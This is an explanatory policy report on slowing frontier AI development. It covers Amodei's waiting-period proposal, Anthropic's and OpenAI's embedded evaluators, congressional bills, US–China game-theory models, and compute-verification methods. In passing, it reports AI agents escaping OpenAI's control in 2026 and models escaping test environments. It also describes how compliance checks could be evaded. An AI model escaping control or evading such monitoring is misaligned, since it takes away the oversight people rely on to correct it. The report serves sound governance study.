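In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project supports the power to block models but expects disputes over how to use it, because the science of risk assessment is so immature. Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research than rely on capability thresholds. A cap is more practical because auditors can count chips more easily than judge whether safety has kept up.

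### How a speed limit could work

Amodei does not object to companies using AI to write data filters or make calculations on their chips more efficient, which they have done for years. He wants to prevent a process in which each model builds the next without people being involved or understanding what is happening. He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to make future frontier models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

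Companies could keep doing research with their older models, so progress would continue during the wait. But a fixed wait becomes more restrictive as progress speeds up. Waiting 90 days adds at most a quarter to the time needed for a new generation that normally takes a year, but it could quadruple the time for one that normally takes a month.

Lifland's model predicts that a wait of this length would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, and they generously assume that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement.

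A rule that covered only large improvements would be easy to evade, because a company could improve its models in many small steps. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed its waiting period. They would need to measure research ability as well as pretraining loss. The rule would also have to cover training data that the new model generates, because that data could transfer the model's abilities to the next one even if the model did no research.

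To check compliance, evaluators could inspect records of who used the new model and for what, compare them with the company's compute use, and interview staff. They could enforce the limit against automated research much better than against occasional advice, because thousands of AI agents doing forbidden research would leave obvious traces, while a researcher who asked the new model for one good idea would leave very few. Work that improves both safety and capabilities would cause the most arguments.

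### What Anthropic has done voluntarily

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, though it can still use it for safety and security work. It has also delayed pretraining of its next generation from November to January at the earliest, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Dozens of technical staff have moved from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following, including several of the most senior capability leads. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

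Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models. The pause lasts until the company's systems for detecting misuse improve. It costs Anthropic sales, but the company can still use unreleased models in its own research.

Amodei calls the six-week training delay "very substantial". In Lifland's model, it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of most white-collar work by about four weeks.

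The mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he optimistically assumes that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add only 12 weeks. Moving senior researchers could slow Anthropic down more than this, but nobody has published an estimate.

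### Embedded evaluators so far

METR's team had begun working inside Anthropic by 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have workspace, company equipment and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. It also reports that Anthropic can't veto the publication of METR's findings, but can require redactions in agreed categories of sensitive information and decides what belongs in those categories.

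Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review of misalignment risks. The terms of METR's November assessment of research acceleration, for which it also had extensive access, were better because METR could publish conclusions that were unwelcome to Anthropic. The assessment was redacted, but METR could disclose when the redactions affected its conclusions, and it published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, although they can't check it.

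Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's standard of independence rules out evaluators who hold its shares. But Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has an interest in having good models on the market. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund evaluators or what access they should have. It plans to propose by 15 December how governments could help.

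OpenAI has moved more slowly. On 12 September, Altman promised outside assessors employee-level access, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four of them, including METR, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but finds that their access falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, which requires only an outside auditor or evaluator, so the accord may have given OpenAI an easier standard to meet than Altman's promise.

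Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. Apollo wants developers to make specific safety claims that evaluators can publicly confirm or refute. That would make it harder for a company to dismiss a bad result, but an outside evaluator such as METR still has no power to stop a training run at Anthropic.

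### Karpf's objection

Dave Karpf argues that the industry should not set its own pace, and that evaluators cannot do their job without government backing. The bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison have that backing, because the law requires banks to admit them and regulators can impose heavy fines. Karpf thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal.

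Karpf argues that pay makes the problem worse. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees they work beside to eventually apply for jobs there, and if evaluators earn the same, he says, the money will come from people invested in Anthropic. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who thinks METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

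Karpf accuses Anthropic of supporting only rules that give it an advantage, such as requirements that competitors adopt tests it already runs. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

In his November essay, Amodei calls for a law that would require evaluators, let the government block models and leave liability in place. His proposed waiting period is more than four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted. If Anthropic had waited for Congress to pass such a law, METR would not have been inside the company in 2026.

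Government backing also doesn't guarantee good supervision. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had found serious weaknesses but did not make the bank fix them in time. Karpf is still right that evaluators should not depend on the companies they judge. One model is the American response to Enron, in which Congress barred auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit and created an oversight board that is funded by fees on listed companies and brokers. A similar fee on AI developers could pay for evaluators whom the developers did not choose.

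### The three proposals in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law. Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Status | When the regulator could act | Other provisions |
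|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Revised proposal | When it finds a model dangerous | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Proposal | Before release, because an advanced model would need approval | Evaluations of models |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | When it finds a model dangerous; it could also limit how fast capabilities grow | Evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |

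The MONITOR Act would put the most burden of proof on developers, since a company could not release an advanced model until the regulator agreed. Under the FRONTIER Act, the regulator would have no binding standard for judging models, which could make its decisions easier to challenge. But requiring approval before release does not by itself restrain a company that uses an unreleased model to build the next one. The SAFE AI Act addresses this gap most directly and comes closest to Amodei's speed limit.

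Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Parekh describes the November midterm elections as a "blue wave", which should help Trahan and Schiff, both Democrats. But Trump has resisted new safety rules, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so none of these bills is likely to become law unless many more Republicans support it or Trump changes his mind.

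Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also not start until 18 months after it became law. If that happened in June 2027, they would start in December 2028, almost a year after the date by which Shane Legg thinks minimal AGI will probably arrive.

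## How the United States and China shape each other's choices

Even if Congress held every American company to a safe pace, the United States and China would each have to guess how the other would respond. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, shows when such guesses lead two countries into a race that both would rather avoid.

### A game with two countries

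Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for RAND, use a deliberately simple model. Two countries choose at the same moment between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. One of them is certain to build AGI. Four numbers determine what each country can expect:

- A is the value of building AGI first.
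- B is the value of coming second, which is smaller.
- x is the chance that a country still comes first if it holds back while its rival accelerates. It is below one half. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.
- c is the expected cost of the added danger, such as war, misuse or loss of control. Both countries bear it if either accelerates.

If the rival accelerates, a country bears c whatever it does, so c plays no part in its decision. Holding back gives it xA + (1 − x)B − c, and accelerating gives it 0.5A + 0.5B − c. Accelerating is better by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is always positive. If the rival holds back, accelerating brings the same gain but also causes c. So when (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does.

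Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. The gain from racing is then 0.3 × 80 = 24. The table shows what one country can expect when c is smaller than this gain and when it is larger.

| Choices | c = 10 | c = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| This country accelerates alone | 74 | 44 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |
| This country holds back alone | 26 | −4 |

When c is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each accelerates and gets 50, although each would get 60 if both held back. A promise to hold back would not last without enforcement, because either country could get 74 by breaking it while the other kept it.

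When c is 40, a country whose rival holds back gets 60 by also holding back and 44 by accelerating, so neither country has a reason to break an agreement to hold back. But if each expects the other to accelerate, both will, because holding back alone is the worst outcome.

In the model, a country's caution never makes anyone safer while its rival races, because both countries bear the full cost c even if the cautious one wins. Under a different assumption, the cost would arise only when an accelerating country built AGI first. With the same A, B and x, c would then have to be below 30 for racing to be the better choice whatever the rival did. If c were above 120, a country would do better to hold back even against a rival certain to accelerate.

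### How much trust restraint needs

Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence resembles the case where c is 40, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Their table, read in the usual order, swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts their text.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too.

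The RAND model has a similar threshold. A country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back exceeds the gain from racing divided by c. It needs to be more than 60% confident when c is 40, but only more than 10% confident when c is 240. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that even far from perfect inspections could sustain an agreement, provided leaders consider the danger very large.

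The two papers therefore differ less on strategy than their terms suggest. Katzke and Futerman assume that a race carries such high risks of war, loss of control and the end of democracy that both states would much rather avoid it. Abraham and colleagues leave the size of the risk open but assume both governments see it the same way. If Washington instead thinks c is 10 and Beijing thinks it is 40, Washington will accelerate whatever Beijing does, and Beijing will expect this and accelerate too.

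The countries' choices also depend on how far off AGI is. In a second version of the RAND model, they choose again in every round until AGI arrives. They can agree to hold back until either accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. If AGI is far off, this threat can sustain restraint as long as both countries get better returns in the meantime from holding back together than from racing. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because a country that breaks the agreement may win before its rival can punish it.

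### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a shared danger, however large, won't necessarily stop a race. In the simplest version, the first country to deploy AGI takes the whole prize, V, if the system is aligned. If it isn't, both countries suffer a loss of D. If the chance that the system is aligned is π and deployment costs I, the first country's expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the second's is −(1 − π)D. The term containing D is the same for both, so it cancels, and a country prefers to go first whenever πV is greater than I.

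Suppose π is 80%, I is 10 and D is 200. Each country would rather deploy first than second once the prize exceeds 12.5, but the first to deploy can expect a net gain only if the prize exceeds 62.5. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. If the prize is 40, deploying first means an expected loss of 18 and deploying second an expected loss of 40, so both countries rush to deploy first. Doubling D raises the upper end of the range to 112.5 and leaves the lower end at 12.5.

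This result depends on comparing first place only with second. If neither country deployed, both would get 0, which is better than losing 18. Tan leaves this option out because the model describes a race already under way, in which each country assumes the other will deploy. The RAND model produces the same result when the rival is certain to accelerate. Tan therefore explains why a race is hard to stop, but does not show that the United States and China must be in one.

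Fear of catastrophe can even speed up the race if each country thinks it is more careful than the other. If American officials believed that an American system had an 80% chance of being aligned and a Chinese one 70%, going first would be worth an extra 20 to them, a tenth of D. Chinese officials could believe the reverse. This is a problem for people who want the United States to win because its companies are safer, since both countries could hurry for the same reason.

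Tan's main remedy is to share the prize. In the example, if the second country were guaranteed about 44% of it, neither would deploy until the prize justified the risk to both countries together. Tan would also require developers to put up a large deposit, which they would lose if they deployed without a safety certificate, but that requires an authority that both countries obey.

Tan expects smaller disasters, or "warning shots", to have no lasting effect on the race. The events of 2026 are mixed evidence for this. The attack on Hugging Face helped persuade American executives to call for slower progress, and OpenAI stopped frontier training for several weeks. But neither government limited the pace of its own developers.

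### More competitors and more information

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled how much safety competing teams would give up. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the winner's level of safety is the chance of avoiding disaster.

In a simple case of the model, capability is a random number from 0 to 1, and every team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, two teams each choose a safety level of 50%, while five teams each choose 20%. The chance of disaster is therefore 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

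If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. A lead of 0.3 permits a safety level of 30%. The lead averages a third with two teams and a sixth with five, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67% and 83%, respectively. The same lead would allow twice as much safety if the teams were less hostile and saw a rival's victory as only half as bad as a disaster.

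The model supports Amodei's view that a bigger lead allows more caution, but it also suggests that countries could become less careful if they learn how far their rivals have got. The teams in the model cannot make agreements, so they can use this information only to judge how much safety they must give up to win. Inspections could still help in a trust dilemma, where a country wants to know whether its rival is keeping to an agreed pace. Publishing capabilities without any agreement on pace could therefore make a race worse.

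Abraham and colleagues object that the 2016 model does not explain why competitors invest in AGI at all. The model also treats every team alike, but several American companies compete with one another as well as with China. An agreement between the two governments would therefore not by itself reduce the number of competitors.

### How careful Chinese developers are

American officials who think Chinese developers are reckless have more reason to race. The evidence partly supports their view, because few leading Chinese labs had published safety evaluations for catastrophic risks by 2025, although some may have run tests without publishing the results.

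Under rules from 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and register their models before they offer generative AI to the Chinese public. A technical standard from February 2024 calls for a set of at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a second set of questions that it should answer. American federal law has no equivalent. But the standard mainly covers political content, discrimination, privacy and similar matters, so a model could pass and still be able to help with a cyberattack or escape from a test environment.

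Chinese organisations have also begun to address more extreme risks. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary commitments to test their models for serious threats and disclose more about frontier risks. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with warning levels and "red lines" for dangers including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Like most American commitments, these carry no penalties if broken.

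Open weights make Chinese safety practices less effective. A company can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads the weights can retrain it to comply, and the company can't take the model back.

### What Beijing says about slowing down

China's government wants AI to stay under human control but has not endorsed a limit on the speed of development. The Business Times' *Under human control* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping urged safeguards at the White House on 24 September 2026, while Trump resisted curbs. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports much the same disagreement in Shenzhen in November, when Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

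Chinese officials and commentators have been suspicious of American proposals. In July, as the two governments prepared for AI talks, state media and commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). In September, Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering" meant to help the United States get ahead. Trump called fears of an AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports both reactions, and also that the rhetoric has since cooled.

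These reactions matter because, in the models, each government will hold back only if it believes the danger is real and the other will hold back too. Chinese leaders have reason to doubt American restraint when the same essay that calls for pacing also asks for tighter export controls. A country could train AI models as fast as possible and still say that people were in charge, so American officials have reason to doubt that "human control" means much in practice.

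Some Chinese experts are optimistic about cooperation. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, an AI governance centre at Fudan University (2026) wrote that the long-term prospects for it "remain promising".

### How a large lead could provoke an attack

A government that expects to lose the race could try to stop the winner. Suppose Beijing considers American domination a loss of 100 and a war a loss of 150, and thinks sabotage would stop the American project but have a 30% chance of starting a war. Sabotage then has an expected loss of 45, so it looks better than waiting if Beijing thinks the chance of American domination is above 45%. Beijing might put that chance at 40% in a close race and 90% if the United States were two years ahead.

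The calculation uses invented numbers, and sabotage would probably delay a project rather than end it. But the calculation shows that the United States could lower the risk of sabotage without giving up its lead. If the United States credibly offered China enough of the benefits to reduce China's loss from 100 to 40, waiting would always be better for China than sabotage.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using threats of sabotage as a deterrent. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To keep a conflict under control, governments would explain in advance how they would escalate, and developers would build large data centres away from cities.

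Nuclear deterrence is easier to maintain because early-warning systems can detect a missile launch, whereas no comparable event marks the approach of superintelligence. A company could make its most important advance by using AI systems as researchers in existing data centres, so China might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. An attack might also achieve little if the company had copies of the model elsewhere.

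A government could also mistake an accident for an attack. If an escaped American AI agent, like those OpenAI lost control of in 2026, got into a Chinese power company's systems, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether Washington had sent it.

The Rideout strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller developed at RAND, would make losing the AGI race less dangerous. In nuclear strategy, a country that can "ride out" an attack and still retaliate has less need to strike first. The AI version would prepare the United States to withstand an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, for example by securing its power grid or keeping military communications working during a cyberattack.

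In the RAND game, such preparation raises B, the value of coming second. If B rose from 20 to 80 in the earlier example, the gain from racing would fall from 24 to 6. Even with c at only 10, a country would then do better to hold back if it was more than 60% sure its rival would too. Another advantage is that the United States can start without China's agreement.

### What the two governments have agreed

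Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. Their May summit in Beijing produced new channels for consultation, though specialists considered the promise of these channels "uncertain" (DigiChina, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*). Their September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). But the two governments then published nearly identical statements that created an AI dialogue and promised a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

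The September statements are the firmest commitments so far, but they are modest. The two countries planned the next exchange for November, but they set no deadline for the incident channel and didn't define what counts as an incident. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

The results of the talks in Shenzhen on 19 November are less clear. The leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but nobody explained what these were. The next day Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued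 efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither agreement and presents human control of AI only as something Xi called for.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | In the White House's written statement | In the State Council's written statement |
| Channel for AI incidents | In the White House's written statement | In the State Council's written statement |
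| "Minimum guardrails" | Agreed, without details | Absent from Xinhua's report |
| People involved in military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | Absent from Xinhua's report |
| AI always under human control | No joint commitment | Xi's proposal |

Bessent's description of the military agreement also varied. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major" military actions and operations. The narrower version would let AI launch small attacks by itself. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). A person who approved a hundred targets a minute would be involved in the decisions but have little control over them.

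An earlier, narrower commitment is better documented. Both governments reported that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed at a November 2024 meeting that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

None of these commitments limits how fast either country improves its models. The incident channel could still prevent an accidental war, and the dialogue could help the governments reach a similar view of the danger, which is a condition for stable restraint in the RAND model. Bessent himself told CNBC that American labs needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

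### What inspectors could check

An agreement on pace would need a way to detect cheating. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman also cite research suggesting that arms control works best when inspectors can easily distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is not widespread in the economy.

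Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, because it would need enormous data centres unlike those for ordinary AI. This has become harder to believe because American companies now use the same kinds of chips to train models, serve customers and run the AI agents that do research.

Some things are still much easier to check than others:

| What to check | Possible method | Main weakness |
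|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Satellite images, electricity use and visits | A country could hide one in a heavy industrial site |
| Number of chips | Factory records and counts on site | Smuggled chips and secret production |
| Location of a chip | Timed signals to trusted computers | Owners could tamper with chips |
| Size of a training run | Saved records and partial reruns | Training on undeclared chips |
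| Research by AI agents | Records of what the agents do | It resembles ordinary use, and the records reveal research secrets |
| Whether a model is aligned | Tests and monitoring | No current method is reliable enough |

Location checks rely on the speed of light. If a chip answers a trusted computer within ten milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of that computer, the farthest a signal could travel each way in that time. Such a check could show that a chip sold to Malaysia was no longer there, but not what it was computing.

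*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes checking training by having chips occasionally save a record of the model weights they hold. The developer would also keep a record of how it trained the model. Inspectors could then repeat short parts of the training to see whether one set of weights led to the next. They would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If 1% of the declared chips were doing forbidden training, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

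Inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about. Even by the low estimate, the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 would fill almost three clusters of 100,000 chips each. China would first have to declare all its chips, including the smuggled ones, and the United States would have to decide whether to believe the total.

Automated research is the hardest activity for countries to limit by agreement. Amodei's waiting period for new models depends on evaluators who can read a company's internal records and interview its staff. Companies in the United States and China would be very reluctant to give the other country's inspectors that access. Software that reported only whether a company had broken a rule could protect some secrets, but both governments would have to trust the software and the chips it ran on.

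Tan warns that good monitoring could also cause a final sprint. While both countries are far from AGI, monitoring reassures them that neither is about to win. Once it shows that one is close, the other may deploy an unsafe system to avoid losing. An agreement would therefore also have to specify what the country in second place gets.

Slow detection of cheating is a greater risk for China than for the United States. Suppose both agree to stop improving their models, China is three months behind, and inspectors take three months to discover secret training. If China cheats at full speed, it will have just caught up when the inspectors find out. If the United States cheats, it will be six months ahead. China therefore has more reason to demand fast, intrusive inspections, while American companies have more reason to refuse them because they have more research secrets to protect.
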